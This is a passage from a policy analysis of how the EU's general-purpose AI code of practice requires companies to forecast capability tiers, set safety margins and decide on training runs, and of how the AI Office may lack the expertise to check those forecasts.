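The EU has the most detailed forecasting duties, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

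A forecast of when a model will reach the next capability tier need not show which planned run will do so. A regulator can still use it to decide when to start asking about individual runs.

The code also contains a version of each method for dealing with error. Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they can define by training compute, time or stage of development. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past estimates had often been too low would therefore have a reason to stay further below the next tier. But the code sets no minimum margin or required level of confidence, so a company in the worked example could defend a margin of either 14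 or 20 points.

Under the code, a forecast can stop a training run on paper, but this is a weak barrier in practice. Companies commit to proceed with development only if they find the risks acceptable, and to act before continuing if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. But each company makes that judgement itself, and it may find a very capable model acceptable if the safeguards are good enough. The actions listed in the code are keeping the model off the market or restricting it, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment, but not cancelling a planned run. Companies also don't have to finish the full assessment until the model goes on the market, which can be long after training.

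The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would need its own expertise to challenge a company's estimates. In a statement published with the code, the experts who led its drafting warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a technical foresight unit. Without one, the office would struggle to judge whether a company's forecast was reasonable or its safety margin large enough.
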